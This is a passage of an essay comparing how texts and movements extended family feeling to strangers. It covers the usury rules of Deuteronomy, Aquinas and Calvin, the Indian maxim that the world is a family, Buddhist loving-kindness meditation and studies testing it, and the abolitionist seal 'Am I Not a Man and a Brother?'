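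Calvin thought the distinction between brother and foreigner no longer applied. His commentary explains the original distinction as fair dealing between nations, since foreigners would have charged Israelites interest. Now that Christ has broken down the wall between Jew and Gentile, he says, Christians must deal fairly with strangers too, though he keeps Paul's priority for fellow believers. The table compares whom each text lets a lender charge interest.

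| Borrower | Deuteronomy | Ambrose on the law | Aquinas | Calvin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor brother | no | no | no | no |
| Rich brother | no, on the usual reading | no | no | yes, within limits |
| Poor foreigner | yes, unless a resident | only an enemy | no | no |
| Rich foreigner | yes, unless a resident | only an enemy | no | yes, within limits |

### Nelson's "universal otherhood"

In *The Idea of Usury* (1949), the American historian and sociologist Benjamin Nelson (1911–1977) traced how the rules on lending at interest to brothers and strangers changed. Donald Nielsen's entry "Nelson, Benjamin" in the *Encyclopedia of Religion and Society* summarises this history in three stages. Ancient Jews and early Christians held a double standard that Nelson called "tribal brotherhood". From the twelfth century, the medieval church experimented with "universal brotherhood". Calvin and other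 Reformers then created "universal otherhood", in which, as Nielsen puts it, "all become brothers by becoming equally others". In this last stage, lenders treat the foreigner and the brother alike because they no longer owe the brother anything special.

Nelson drew on the German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920), who held that the oldest trade took place only between tribes, an account reproduced in Oregon State University's *The Development of Commerce*. Neighbours and kin helped one another without payment, which Weber called brotherliness, while people bargained with outsiders as hard as they could. In the lectures published as *General Economic History*, he argued that capitalism brought calculation into dealings among kin and made dealings with foreigners less ruthless. Religions that preached brotherliness towards everyone therefore came into conflict with the market, where people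 attend to the goods and not to each other. *Max Weber on the Market's Impersonality and Ethic* argues that Weber departed from this impersonal picture when he described actual markets.

Nelson added a history of how the barrier fell in one area, through changing readings of two Bible verses. The writer Lewis Hyde, discussed in First Things' *Usury and Brotherhood*, similarly describes the law of Moses as a circle with gifts inside and market exchange at the edge. He sees the usury debate as a long attempt to set the circle's radius, which Christians had made infinite.

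### What moved the line

Nelson's thesis gives theology much of the credit or blame. Jones (2023) reports in *John Calvin's Financial Ethic of Usury* that nearly all economic historians and theologians who have studied the matter think Calvin's approval of usury greatly changed the European economy. They disagree about whether economic change prompted that approval.

The dates suggest that Calvin did not play the main part in making interest acceptable. The triple contract and the accepted grounds for compensation were older than he was. The Fuggers, a Catholic banking family from Augsburg, were already earning exchange profits that worked like interest. England legalised interest of up to 10 per cent in 1545, the year de Sachin wrote. Philip Melanchthon, Luther's colleague, had approved of interest before Calvin did, and Stückelberger says that nobody published Calvin's letter until 1565.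 Calvin's reasoning may still have eased the consciences of those who, like de Sachin, wanted permission from the Bible.

Economic change does not explain everything either. Martin Luther lived through the same commercial boom and attacked the Fuggers by name. Gilbreath reports that he regarded any charge on a loan as usury and as a breach of the command to love one's neighbour as oneself. Luther and Calvin both believed that Christians owe love to every neighbour, but they disagreed about whether a fair charge to a prosperous borrower violates that duty.

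Historians have also objected to the first stage. Gvaryahu cites a 1999 article on these laws by Thomas Moser, subtitled "The Myth of Tribal Brotherhood". The evidence above gives some reasons for doubt: the brotherhood rested on a covenant, the lending laws protected resident aliens, and the foreigner may have been a merchant. The Talmudic ideal shows that some Jews widened the protection independently of the Gospel.

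The third stage fits Calvin's words poorly. He thought usury unlawful wherever it offended against "equity and brotherly union", and he kept free lending for the poor, so he moved the special duty to the poor rather than abolishing it. *First Things* likewise finds Hyde unfair to Calvin. Nelson's account of what happened afterwards is better supported. Lenders today often charge poor borrowers more than rich ones because the poor are more likely to default, which reverses Calvin's first limit.

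### Was equal treatment a gain?

Whether equal treatment helps the foreigner depends on which rule applies to everyone. Under Deuteronomy, an Israelite could lend six measures of wheat to a hungry foreign farmer and lawfully demand seven, but could demand only six from a fellow Israelite. Under Calvin's limits, he must accept six from either, so the foreigner gains and the Israelite borrower loses nothing. In a market where every borrower pays the going rate, both owe seven. The foreigner pays no less than before and the brother loses his protection, which is the outcome Nelson's phrase suggests.

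Even then the foreigner may be better off in other ways. Nobody can cite Ambrose to justify ruining him, he can use the same courts, and any legal ceiling on interest covers him too. He may also find it easier to borrow, since a lender who earns interest has a reason to deal with people he does not know. These changes help a merchant but do little for a farmer whose only spare measure goes to the lender every year.

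Aristotle expected affection to weaken as the family grew, but with lending, cost was a more immediate problem. A villager who had to lend freely to his neighbours might face a few requests a year, but a Geneva merchant who owed the same to everyone in Europe would soon have had nothing left. Aquinas applied the duty in full to everyone, and lenders found ways around it. Calvin made it affordable by limiting it to people in need. He still called such a person a "poor brother", but the borrower's claim now rested on his poverty, and a lender could honour it without thinking of him as family.

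## Indian teachings that the world is a family and every being one's mother

Calvin's lender could treat a poor stranger fairly without thinking of him as family. Several Indian teachers were more interested in getting people to think of strangers as family, and some devised exercises for doing so. The best-known statement of the idea is the Sanskrit phrase *vasudhaiva kutumbakam*, "the earth itself is a family". In the couplet it comes from, small-minded people ask whether someone is one of their own or a stranger, while for people of noble conduct the whole earth is a family.

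### The jackal's verse

In the *Hitopadesha*, a Sanskrit collection of fables written sometime between the ninth and fifteenth centuries, a villain recites this couplet. A jackal wants to eat a plump deer and sets out to win its trust. The deer's old friend, a crow, warns against taking in someone whose family and character nobody knows. He tells of a cat who talked piously about hospitality and non-violence until a blind vulture let him into its tree, where he ate the nestlings. The jackal replies that the crow was also a stranger when he met the deer, and then recites the verse.

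The deer lets the jackal stay. Edwin Arnold's English version, *The Winning of Friends*, leaves out the verse but keeps the rest of the plot. The jackal leads the deer to a wheatfield, where the farmer catches it in a snare. The jackal refuses to gnaw through the strings because they are made of sinew and he is fasting. The crow tells the deer to play dead, the farmer takes away the net, and the deer runs off. The farmer throws his club at the deer and kills the jackal instead.

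The historian of science Meera Nanda, in The Wire's *vasudhaiva kutumbakam and the way of the jackal*, concludes that nobody meant the phrase as an instruction to love others like family. That goes too far, because a swindler's use of a maxim suggests that people already respected it. In the story around the fable, a mouse tells it to a different crow who wants to be his friend, to prove that predator and prey can never be friends. But the crow persists, the mouse gives in, and the two become travelling companions. The collection therefore teaches caution about strangers while allowing that they can become friends.

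Bharatendu's *the hoax called vasudhaiva kutumbakam 3* (2008), a polemical blog post, traces the verse through other works. In the *Panchatantra*, an older collection of fables, a scholar recites it to persuade his companions to share their earnings with an unlearned friend. Bharatendu describes the scholar as a fool killed by his own naivety, but the scholar dies later because he and the other scholars bring a dead lion back to life, not because he was generous. The unlearned friend climbs a tree and survives.

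In the *Maha Upanishad*, one of the Hindu scriptures known as the minor Upanishads, the verse describes a sage who has reached the highest spiritual state. He carries out his worldly duties but has inwardly given up every attachment, so he does not sort people into friends and strangers. His attitude differs from most people's love for their relatives, which includes a good deal of attachment.

The verse also appears in some versions of the tales of King Vikrama, where it illustrates generosity. In one tale the king gives away everything he owns, then offers a priest one of four magic gems he has just received. The priest's family cannot agree on which to choose, so the king gives them all four. In another, a jealous rival obtains gold by repeatedly submitting to death in a fire. Vikrama jumps into the flames in his place and uses the wish he earns to let the rival have the gold without the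 ordeal. Bharatendu denies that these tales concern universal brotherhood, but a king who suffers for a jealous rival at least ignores the line between his own people and others.

It is uncertain which of these works came first. Bharatendu argues that the *Maha Upanishad* did, because the verse is part of the argument there, while other works quote it as an existing saying. He adds that the eleventh-century philosopher Ramanuja knew this Upanishad, but the line he reports Ramanuja quoting comes from its opening, so the chapter containing the verse could be later. None of these works sets out what a person who thinks of the earth as a family must give, or to whom.

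### The family as a G20 theme

Jeanette Rodrigues writes in the *Deccan Herald* that Rajiv Gandhi used the phrase *vasudhaiva kutumbakam* ("the world is a family") in 1989 to challenge the division of countries into first, second and third worlds. Brookings' *'Vasudhaiva kutumbakam' for the 21st century* finds that Indian leaders from Nehru to Modi have often invoked the phrase but rarely explained it.

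India made the saying that the world is a family the theme of its presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, from December 2022 to November 2023. The official English version was "One Earth, One Family, One Future". In *Today, India commences its G20 Presidency*, Modi (2022) was more specific than most of his predecessors. He wrote that, as in our own families, those with the greatest needs must be our first concern, and he promised to work to keep geopolitics out of the supply of food, fertiliser and medicine. China reportedly objected to the Sanskrit wording in G20 documents because Sanskrit is not an official language of the United Nations.

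India's conduct has been mixed. It pressed the G20 to admit the African Union as a permanent member, which the group did at the Delhi summit in September 2023. But that July India had banned exports of non-basmati white rice to hold down prices at home, while still allowing sales to governments that asked for help with food security. A government may reasonably feed its own citizens first, but that is graded love, and Modi had promised to rank people by need.

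Critics have also asked how the phrase fits with the treatment of minorities in India. In *VHP and Indology*, Hatcher (1994) summarised his article questioning its use by the Vishva Hindu Parishad, a Hindu nationalist organisation that combined talk of one world family with hostility to other religious communities. Nanda makes the same charge against the present government and compares nationalists who quote the verse to the jackal. Bharatendu makes nearly the opposite objection, that politicians use an old verse about sages to pass off modern internationalism as ancient Hindu teaching. The charge of exclusion applies more to how speakers use the verse than to its wording, which leaves nobody out.

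### A mother and her only child

Buddhist teachers also used family feeling as a model, and they gave instructions for acquiring it. The *Metta Sutta* is a short discourse from the scriptures of Theravada, the Buddhist tradition of Sri Lanka and much of South-East Asia. *Metta* means goodwill or loving-kindness, the wish that others be happy. The discourse extends this wish to every living being, weak or strong, seen or unseen, near or far, born or about to be born. Its best-known passage compares this goodwill to a mother's care for her only child, whom she would protect with her life.

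Translators differ on what the comparison with a mother covers. In the version on Access to Insight, the meditator should cultivate "a boundless love towards all beings" just as a mother would protect her only child, which suggests that he should love everyone as she loves the child. In the Pali original, printed beside an English version in Reading Faithfully's *Sutta Nipāta 1.8*, the mother protects her child and the meditator develops a boundless mind or heart. The American monk Thanissaro argues that the meditator should therefore guard his own goodwill as carefully as she guards the child. The first reading is more natural for most readers, but no one could do what it requires, since a person can give up his life for only one set of people.

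On either reading, the comparison keeps the strength of a mother's devotion but drops its restriction to her own child. She would die for her child because it is the only one she has, and the meditator must find the same steadiness without that reason. Geoffrey Hinton's recent proposal to build a mother's care into AI systems relies on the same devotion. The Access to Insight version of the discourse also warns against hankering after "association with families", which refers to the lay households that fed monks, not to family life. Another translation, the *Karaṇīya Mettā Sutta*, has "no greed for supporters".

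### Buddhaghosa's order and the bandits

Buddhaghosa, a monk who worked in Sri Lanka in the fifth century CE, presented goodwill as an exercise in stages in his manual the *Visuddhimagga* ("Path of Purification"). The meditator begins by wishing himself happiness and freedom from suffering. Buddhaghosa thinks nobody would reach deep concentration this way even in a hundred years. This first stage is meant to serve as an example, because someone who notices how much he wants to be happy can see that others want it too.

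He next turns to a person he likes and respects, such as a teacher, then to a very dear friend, then to someone he neither likes nor dislikes, and finally to an enemy. He moves on from each person only when the feeling comes easily. Mencius also told King Xuan to carry a feeling from an easy case to a harder one, but he did not want the king to end up feeling the same about everyone.

Buddhaghosa gives practical reasons for not starting loving-kindness meditation with the person one loves most. The slightest misfortune to a very dear friend makes the meditator want to weep. Sexual love is a worse problem, which he illustrates with the story of a man who asked an elder where to direct his goodwill. Told to choose someone he loved, the man chose his wife and spent the night fighting with the wall of his room. Buddhaghosa calls ill will the distant enemy of loving-kindness and greed its "near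 enemy", the fault most easily mistaken for it, because both greed and loving-kindness involve seeing what is good in a person.

Anger at the enemy may block the last stage, and Buddhaghosa lists many remedies for when ordinary goodwill fails. One is to remember that in the endless round of rebirth it is hard to find a being who has never been one's mother, father, brother, sister or child. The man who makes you angry may, as your mother in a past life, have carried you in the womb and cleaned up after you without disgust.

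The exercise is complete when the barriers between the four kinds of person are gone, and Buddhaghosa provides a test. Suppose the meditator is sitting with a friend, a neutral person and an enemy when bandits arrive and demand one of the four to kill as a sacrifice. If he thinks they should take the enemy, or either of the others, the barriers remain. He also fails if he thinks "let them take me", because he is one of the four and is wishing harm on himself. He passes when he would not hand over any of the four.

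This is much more demanding than Hierocles' exercise, in which Dion pulls everyone closer but his brother remains nearer to him than the Persian. The ancient commentator told the Stoics that nobody is as attached to a remote foreigner as to himself. Buddhaghosa could agree that this is true of untrained people but claim that training changes it. His evidence is the experience of meditators, which is hard for others to check. The test also measures an attitude without settling what to do. If the bandits will kill all four unless they get one, equal goodwill gives the meditator no way to choose, and he would still need something like Hecato's lot.

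However, equal goodwill need not mean identical treatment. Buddhaghosa compares loving-kindness and three related attitudes to those of a mother with four sons. She wants the small child to grow up, the sick one to recover and the one in the prime of youth to enjoy it for long, and she does not worry about the son who is managing his own affairs. Her attitude to each son depends on his situation, not on favouritism.

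### Every being as a former mother

Tibetan Buddhists made the thought that Buddhaghosa used against anger into the starting point of a whole practice. They trace it to the Indian teacher Atisha, who came to Tibet in the eleventh century, and Tsongkhapa set it out at length in 1402 in his *Great Treatise on the Stages of the Path to Enlightenment*. Before the practice proper, the meditator evens out his feelings towards a friend, an enemy and a neutral person. He reflects that over many lives each has been his friend and his enemy many times, so that present likes and dislikes are a poor guide. He then works through seven steps:

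1. He recognises that every being has been his mother.
2. He remembers the kindness that each showed him as a mother, beginning with his present mother, who carried, fed and protected him.
3. He wishes to repay that kindness.
4. He feels affection for all beings, as for a dear child, and wants them to be happy.
5. He feels compassion, and wants them to be free from suffering.
6. He resolves to bring this about himself.
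7. He resolves to become a Buddha, because only a Buddha could do it fully.

The argument for the first step is that rebirth has no beginning, so each of us has had countless lives, and every birth from a womb or an egg requires a mother. Suppose that in any one life there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that a particular being is your mother. After ten trillion lives, the chance that she has never been your mother is about 1 in 22,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. But this reasoning requires the chance in each life to stay above some fixed minimum. If the number of beings is also unlimited, as Tibetan writers often say, the chance for any particular one might be vanishingly small, and the conclusion would no longer follow. People who do not believe in rebirth have no reason to accept the first step, though they might use it as an exercise of imagination.

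A harder problem is that the same calculation makes every being your former murderer. If past motherhood is a reason for gratitude, past murder looks like a reason for resentment. The preliminary exercise produces impartiality by using both facts, which cancel out, but the seven steps use only past motherhood. A defender can reply that this choice is deliberate, because the aim is to develop love, and gratitude does that better than grievance. But then the practice depends on the decision to love everyone, and the facts about past lives help to carry it out.

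The practice of seeing every being as one's mother draws on gratitude, which the *Metta Sutta* does not require. The meditator first regards other beings as a grown child regards a mother they are indebted to, and later as a parent regards a child. Every being counts as a mother, but the meditator's mother in this life keeps a special role, because the meditator learns the feeling from her. This can make the practice painful for people whose mothers were cruel, and modern teachers often tell them to begin with someone else who cared for them.

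Thinking of countless past relatives can also weaken affection for particular people. In the *Therigatha*, a collection of verses by early Buddhist nuns, Ubbiri weeps in a cremation ground for her daughter Jiva. She hears that 84,000 daughters called Jiva have been burned there, and the Buddha asks which of them she is mourning. The question frees her from grief. Aristotle feared that a father with a thousand sons would care little about any of them, but in Ubbiri's story a similar thought relieves suffering. Reiko Ohnuma, in *Ties That Bind* (2012), shows that Indian Buddhists treated a mother's love both as a model for a Buddha's compassion and as a prime example of the attachment that causes suffering. The dilution objection is therefore not much of a problem for them. They want to lose the exclusive attachment to one's own child, provided that the concern survives. Whether it does is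 an empirical question, and the story describes only Ubbiri's grief.

### Shantideva's argument without kinship

Shantideva, an eighth-century Indian monk, argued for equal concern for everyone without calling anyone a mother. In the eighth chapter of the *Bodhicaryavatara*, his poem on the path to becoming a Buddha, he observes that everyone wants happiness and dreads suffering, then asks what is so special about him that he should protect only himself.

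An objector may say that he has no reason to prevent other people's pain because it does not hurt him. Shantideva replies that the objector's own future pain does not hurt him now either, yet he takes precautions against it. Shantideva also denies that the future person will still be him. Like other Buddhists, he thinks that a person is a series of changing states with no lasting self, as a queue is only the people in it. The objector may also say that each person should deal with his own pain. Shantideva answers that a hand pulls a thorn from the foot even though the foot's pain does not belong to the hand. He concludes that pain has no owner in the sense the objector needs, so if any pain is worth preventing, all of it is.

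Plato also compared a united city to a body with a hurt finger, but he wanted to create that unity through law and kinship terms. Shantideva thinks the boundary between people has never been as important as they suppose.

The argument has two weak points. First, it might work in reverse. If my future pain belongs to no lasting self, perhaps I should stop worrying about it rather than start worrying about yours. Shantideva answers that nobody disputes that pain should be prevented. This is fair against ordinary opponents, who do look after their own futures, but it relies on their concern without justifying it. The second weak point is the idea of pain without an owner. Paul Williams objected in *Altruism and Reality* (1998) that a pain has to be somebody's pain, and that compassion makes no sense if there is nobody to feel it for. Later philosophers have defended a weaker version of the argument,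 in which people exist for everyday purposes but the difference between them is not deep enough to justify caring only about oneself.

Shantideva does not expect the argument alone to change anyone's feelings, so he recommends repeated practice. He points out that people already think of a body that grew from their parents' fluids as "I", so habit could extend this thought to other bodies. His method starts from people's care for themselves, while the other methods start from care for a child or a mother. It does not rely on kin feeling, so there is no preference for kin to remove. It also gives less guidance about family duties. In Aquinas's case of one loaf, a hungry father and a starving stranger, Shantideva would feed the stranger, as Aquinas did. If both were starving, nothing in Shantideva's argument would favour the father.

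### Trials of loving-kindness meditation

Psychologists have tested short versions of these exercises, mostly adapted from the Theravada sequence. Hutcherson, Seppala and Gross (2008), in *Loving-Kindness Meditation Increases Social Connectedness*, randomly assigned 93 people to one of two exercises lasting a few minutes. The meditation group imagined two loved ones standing on either side of them and sending their love, then opened their eyes and directed the same feeling at a photograph of a stranger. The comparison group imagined two acquaintances, then paid attention to the stranger's features. Afterwards, the meditators felt more connected and more positive towards the stranger. They also responded more positively on an implicit test, in which attitudes are inferred from reaction times.

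Because the comparison group also imagined people and looked at a face, the difference probably comes from the warm feeling. The study is therefore unusually good evidence that affection for loved ones can extend to a stranger. But participants saw the stranger only in a photograph, the researchers measured the effect immediately, and nobody had to give anything up.

Kang, Gray and Dovidio (2014), in *The Nondiscriminating Heart*, ran a longer trial on attitudes to Black people and homeless people. They randomly assigned 101 adults who belonged to neither group to six weeks of loving-kindness practice, six weeks of discussing loving-kindness without practising it, or a waiting list. Implicit bias fell only among those who practised. The comparison with the discussion group suggests that hearing about universal love is not enough to reduce this bias. Lower stress accounted for part of the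 drop in bias against homeless people, but not for the drop in bias against Black people.

With about 34 people in each group, the estimates are imprecise, and implicit bias is a doubtful stand-in for behaviour. Forscher and colleagues (2019) pooled 492 studies of ways to change implicit measures and found little sign that such changes led people to behave differently.

Two other small trials measured conduct. In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering* (Weng et al., 2013), 41 people practised daily for two weeks. One group directed compassion at a loved one, themselves, a stranger and a difficult person, close to Buddhaghosa's order. The other learned to reinterpret upsetting events. Afterwards, participants watched one player treat another unfairly in a game and could spend their own money to make the unfair player give the other more. The compassion group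 spent nearly twice as much.

Condon and colleagues (2013) seated each participant in a waiting room where actors occupied the other chairs, and a woman then came in on crutches, in obvious pain. Half of those who had taken an eight-week meditation course gave up their seat, against 16 per cent of those on a waiting list for the course. Some of the meditators had trained in compassion and others in mindfulness, a practice of attending to present experience, and the two groups did about equally well. With only 39 participants, the trial could easily have missed a difference, but it gives no support to the idea that the thought of loving everybody made people stand up.

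Kreplin, Farias and Brazil (2018) were more sceptical. In *The Limited Prosocial Effects of Meditation*, a review of randomised trials in healthy adults, they found moderate overall gains in compassion and empathy, but no reliable effect on aggression, prejudice or feelings of connection. The gains in compassion appeared only when the comparison group did nothing, and only when a co-author of the study had taught the meditation. Both patterns suggest that expectations explain some of the benefit, since teachers can convey the result they hope for, and people on a waiting list know they have received nothing. The review combined several kinds of meditation, so it does not isolate the effect of loving-kindness meditation, and its finding on prejudice is in tension with the result of Kang and colleagues.

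None of these trials used the seven Tibetan steps or compared calling strangers "mother" with wishing them well in plain words. The participants practised for minutes or weeks, while Buddhaghosa wrote for monks who might practise for years.

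## The abolitionist slogan "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?"

Buddhist meditators were trying to change their own feelings, but the British campaigners against the slave trade needed an Act of Parliament, so they had to move people who were not trying to become more compassionate. In 1787 they adopted a seal showing a chained African asking, "Am I not a Man and a Brother?"

### From a committee's seal to a hair pin

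Twelve men, most of them Quakers, formed a committee in London in May 1787 to end Britain's trade in enslaved Africans. Thomas Clarkson, the committee's travelling investigator, recounts the choice of its seal in *The History of the Rise, Progress, and Accomplishment of the Abolition*, though he was away collecting evidence at the time. On 16 October a sub-committee presented a design of an African in chains, kneeling on one knee with both hands raised to heaven. The motto, "Am I Not a Man and a Brother?", ran round the edge "as if he was uttering the words himself". The committee approved the design and ordered an engraving.

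The potter Josiah Wedgwood, who had joined the committee that summer, copied the seal as a small cameo with a black figure on a white ground. Chipstone's *Printed ceramics* says that he commissioned the seal itself from his modeller, William Hackwood, but Bristol Museums' *Abolition medallion* agrees with Clarkson that the sub-committee's design came first. Wedgwood gave away many of the cameos, including five hundred to Clarkson, who says that the recipients passed them on. Some people had them set in gold on the lids of snuff boxes, and women wore them in bracelets and as hair pins. The Birmingham Museum of Art notes that nobody had patented or copyrighted the design, so other manufacturers could copy it freely. Understanding Slavery's *Abolition Seal* lists milk jugs among the results, along with boxes and bowls for the tobacco and sugar that enslaved people grew.

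The committee wanted to stop British ships from carrying more people out of Africa, and had declared that it did not aim to free those already enslaved in the West Indies. It could therefore present the man on its seal as a brother while leaving him in chains, at least for the time being. Charles James Fox told the House of Commons in 1791 that personal freedom was the first right of every human being. In the same speech he agreed with William Wilberforce, who led the campaign in Parliament, that freeing slaves all at once might be dangerous, like exposing a man who had never seen daylight to the midday sun.

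### The argument in the question

The motto compresses an argument with four steps:

1. The enslaved African is a man.
2. All human beings descend from one couple, Adam and Eve.
3. People who descend from the same parents are brothers and sisters.
4. Nobody may own a brother.

Most British Christians in 1787 would have accepted the first three. The Bible says that God "made of one blood all nations of men" (Acts 17:26), and the Qur'an similarly traces all nations to one male and one female. Samuel Sewall, a Boston judge, had already argued in *The Selling of Joseph* (1700) that all men, as sons of Adam, have an equal right to liberty.

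The fourth step is weaker than it looks, so a slaveholder could accept the first three and still keep his slaves. The law of Moses protects only fellow Israelites as brothers, and abolitionists had to extend that protection to everyone, as Aquinas had done with the ban on charging interest. The New Testament did not settle the matter either, since Paul never plainly told Philemon to free Onesimus.

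In a sermon at Manchester that autumn, Clarkson used an argument that avoids this difficulty. He called the African a stranger with the same passions and feelings as the congregation, and argued that the trade therefore broke the rule against doing to others what we would not want done to ourselves. That reasoning would hold even if Africans and Europeans had no common ancestor.

### Noah's curse

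Defenders of slavery could also accept that Africans were kin and still justify enslaving them. In Genesis 9, Noah's son Ham sees his father drunk and naked, and Noah curses Ham's son Canaan to be "a servant of servants" to his brothers. Many Christians believed that Africans were Ham's descendants, and some concluded that God had assigned them to slavery. On this reading, the African is a brother, but he belongs to a disgraced branch of the family and inherits its low rank.

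Sewall had replied that Noah cursed only Canaan, and that Africans descended from Cush, another of Ham's sons. He added that nobody should volunteer to carry out God's vengeance. Ottobah Cugoano, who was born on the Gold Coast, enslaved in the Caribbean and freed in England, turned the story against the planters in *Thoughts and Sentiments on the Evil and Wicked Traffic of the Slavery and Commerce of the Human Species* (1787). He wrote that some historians thought a few Canaanites had fled to Cornwall, so the cursed line might survive among the slaveholders of the West Indies.

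The committee took scriptural defences of the slave trade seriously. When the pamphlet *Scriptural Researches on the Licitness of the Slave Trade* began to persuade people in 1788, James Ramsay, a clergyman who had lived in the West Indies for twenty years, wrote a reply based on the Bible. The committee printed three thousand copies of it.

### Separate origins

Some nineteenth-century writers, the polygenists, denied the second step instead. They held that each race had a separate origin and was a distinct species, while their opponents, the monogenists, held that all races had a common origin. The Philadelphia physician Samuel Morton, who collected and measured skulls, gave American polygenists much of their material. The southern surgeon Josiah Nott and the Egyptologist George Gliddon popularised the theory in *Types of Mankind*, which sold out as soon as it appeared in April 1854.

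Polygenists held that the human races had separate origins. If they were right, the man on the medallion was not a brother to white people, but slaveholders also could not use Noah's curse to justify slavery, because the curse requires everyone to descend from one family. Many religious southerners disliked the theory because it contradicted Genesis. John Bachman, a Lutheran pastor and naturalist in Charleston, argued in 1850 that all human beings belong to one species with one origin. He still defended slavery, accepting the kinship the slogan claimed but rejecting the conclusion abolitionists drew from it.

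### Douglass in 1854

Three months after *Types of Mankind* appeared, Frederick Douglass replied to the polygenists in a commencement address at Western Reserve College in Ohio, where students had invited him over the faculty's objections. Douglass had escaped from slavery in Maryland in 1838 and become the best-known Black abolitionist in the United States. His address, *The Claims of the Negro Ethnologically Considered*, treats "man" and "brother" as separate claims. He remarks that proving a being was a man had once been enough to prove that he shared everyone's ancestry, but that science had now separated the two questions.

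Douglass deals with the first claim quickly. The Richmond *Examiner* had defended slavery by claiming that the Negro is not a man. Douglass answers that Black people speak, reason, hope and acquire knowledge, and that a person need not equal Daniel Webster in logic to count as human, since very few white people would pass that test.

Douglass is more cautious about common ancestry. He concedes that, apart from the Bible, nobody can prove either one origin or several, and he asks only which the evidence favors. Much of his case is a critique of method. He points out that Morton wanted to separate the ancient Egyptians from Black Africans, yet described the Egyptians as brown, with noses wide at the end, rather thick lips and curly black hair. Morton also allowed the Copts of Egypt some mixture of Greek, Arabian and "perhaps even negro blood", and Douglass says the word "even" reveals the spirit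 of the research. He adds that illustrators drew the finest European heads beside the most distorted African ones.

He then argues that circumstances alter bodies. In Ireland he had addressed a crowd of poor people whose posture and features reminded him of plantation slaves, while he found educated Irish people as handsome as any in the world. This evidence is weak, and he admits that it proves "nothing positively". Elsewhere he asserts that intellect always comes from the mother, which is false. But modern genetics has confirmed his main conclusion, that humans share a common origin, and he had reason to suspect his opponents' motives. He estimates that ninety-nine in a hundred American advocates of separate origins also thought white people entitled to enslave Africans. He grants that his own side had an interest in the answer too.

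Near the end, Douglass asks what would follow if all this reasoning were unsound, and answers that the Negro's rights would be exactly the same. He argues that rights rest on a common basis "because all mankind have the same wants, arising out of a common nature", and that creatures with different origins could still share that nature. Distant kin are too weakly related to give us an evolutionary reason to help them. Douglass makes a comparable point about morality, that nobody has to prove their ancestry before claiming liberty.

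Douglass spends most of two hours on ancestry, though he says the right to freedom does not depend on common origin. He discusses it at length because he thinks public belief in it affects whether Black people get their freedom. He says they will rise in America "precisely in proportion" as people recognise human brotherhood. He argues that once people accept the idea that humans had several origins, a system of grades and classes begins to look natural, and he points to slaveholders who had used the doctrine in that year's congressional debates on Nebraska.

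He dismisses as "scientific moonshine" any theory that would make one kind of human being a brother to the orang-utan and another a brother to the angels. Polygenists had placed Africans next to apes, so he had good reason to separate humans from apes. Still, he argues for Black equality by drawing a firm line between humans and other animals.

Douglass kept using family language. In *The Present and Future of the Colored Race in America* (1863), he demanded Black Americans' "complete adoption into the great national family of America", which he explained meant perfect civil and political equality. Adoption makes people kin without common descent, so no ethnologist could refute this claim to kinship, though the existing family still decides whom to admit. In an 1884 interview, Douglass returned to common origins and said that God had "made but one race".

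### A brother on his knees

The word "brother" suggests equality, but the picture shows an African man kneeling to ask the question, which leaves the viewer to decide the answer. Rumble Museum's *1787 Antislavery Medallion* describes a man who begs humbly, threatens no rebellion and would receive freedom gratefully. It also repeats the criticism that such an image does not encourage solidarity with him. Hull Museums' *Anti-Slavery Medallion* adds that the design appealed to white Europeans' view of themselves. Marcus Wood, a historian of the imagery of slavery, argues more broadly in *The Horrible Gift of Freedom* (2010) that abolitionist art presented liberty as something white people gave to passive Black recipients.

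Events and writing of the time support the critics. Cugoano and Olaudah Equiano, both formerly enslaved, belonged to the Sons of Africa, a London group that wrote letters in its own name to politicians and newspapers. In 1791 enslaved people in the French colony of Saint-Domingue began the revolt that created Haiti. Neither group resembled the kneeling man on the seal. Even in *The Negro's Complaint*, which the white English poet William Cowper wrote for the same campaign, the African speaker accuses the buyers and ends by telling them, "Prove that you have human feelings, / Ere you proudly question ours."

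A defender can say that the posture suited its audience. Opponents of abolition were warning Members of Parliament about the massacre of planters, and a kneeling man with chained wrists would not frighten them. His hands are also clasped and raised, so a Christian viewer might have seen someone at prayer. Wedgwood sent some medallions to Benjamin Franklin in February 1788, according to Google Arts & Culture. Franklin watched his friends' faces as they looked at them and thought the figure might do as much good as the best written pamphlet. He expected it to procure "favour" for the oppressed. His account is respectable evidence that the image moved people, but the word "favour" implies a superior giving something to an inferior.

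From 1825 onwards, British women founded anti-slavery societies that spread a second version of the image, in which a chained woman, kneeling like the man in the original, asks, "Am I not a Woman and a Sister?" It corrected the male bias of "brother" and gave white women a particular reason to act. Jean Fagan Yellin, in *Women and Sisters* (1989), shows that white American feminists borrowed the figure to describe their own subjection, while Black women such as Sojourner Truth recast it as a woman who stood up and spoke for herself. The women's societies were often bolder than the committee that produced the original image. Elizabeth Heyrick, a founding member in Birmingham, had called for immediate emancipation in 1824, when most male leaders still wanted to proceed gradually.

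The ranking is explicit in a later colonial phrase. After the United States took the Philippines from Spain in 1898 and went to war with Filipinos who wanted independence, William Howard Taft, the first American civil governor, called them "little brown brothers". He reportedly told President McKinley that they would need fifty or a hundred years of close supervision before they could govern themselves. Taft meant the phrase kindly, and he was more generous than the American soldiers who sang that the Filipino might be Taft's brother but was no friend of theirs. But he assumed that the older brother would decide when the younger had grown up. Filipinos got schools and roads but could not choose their own government. The Philippines became independent in 1946.

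### What the image can take credit for

Parliament received just over a hundred petitions against the slave trade in 1788. Manchester's alone carried more than ten thousand names, in a town of about fifty thousand people. In 1792 there were 519 petitions, with around 390,000 names by the historian Seymour Drescher's count. Clarkson calculated from his travel notes that 300,000 people had also given up West Indian sugar. That year the Commons voted to end the trade from 1796, but the Lords put off a decision. Britain finally abolished the trade in 1807 and slavery in most of its colonies in 1833.

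The medallion can hardly explain the first wave of petitions. Clarkson found Manchester already eager in the autumn of 1787, about when the committee was approving the design, and Wedgwood made his first cameos only late that year. The medallion could have helped produce the much larger response of 1792. Clarkson lists it among the things that increased public hatred of the trade in 1789 and 1790, but alongside Cowper's poem, which supporters sent around the country by the thousand, a steady newspaper campaign, and a printed plan of the slave ship *Brookes*. The plan shows 450 people packed side by side, each man in a space six feet by sixteen inches. It makes no appeal to kinship, and Clarkson says that everyone who saw it was impressed.

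Nobody knows how many people had a medallion. Hull Museums puts the number at over 200,000, while Bristol Museums says it is unknown. Bristol Museums also calls the medallion the first campaign badge. People mostly wear badges for causes they already support, so the medallion's popularity could be a result of antislavery feeling as much as a cause. Nobody compared towns that had the image with towns that did not, or tested the kneeling figure without the word "brother".

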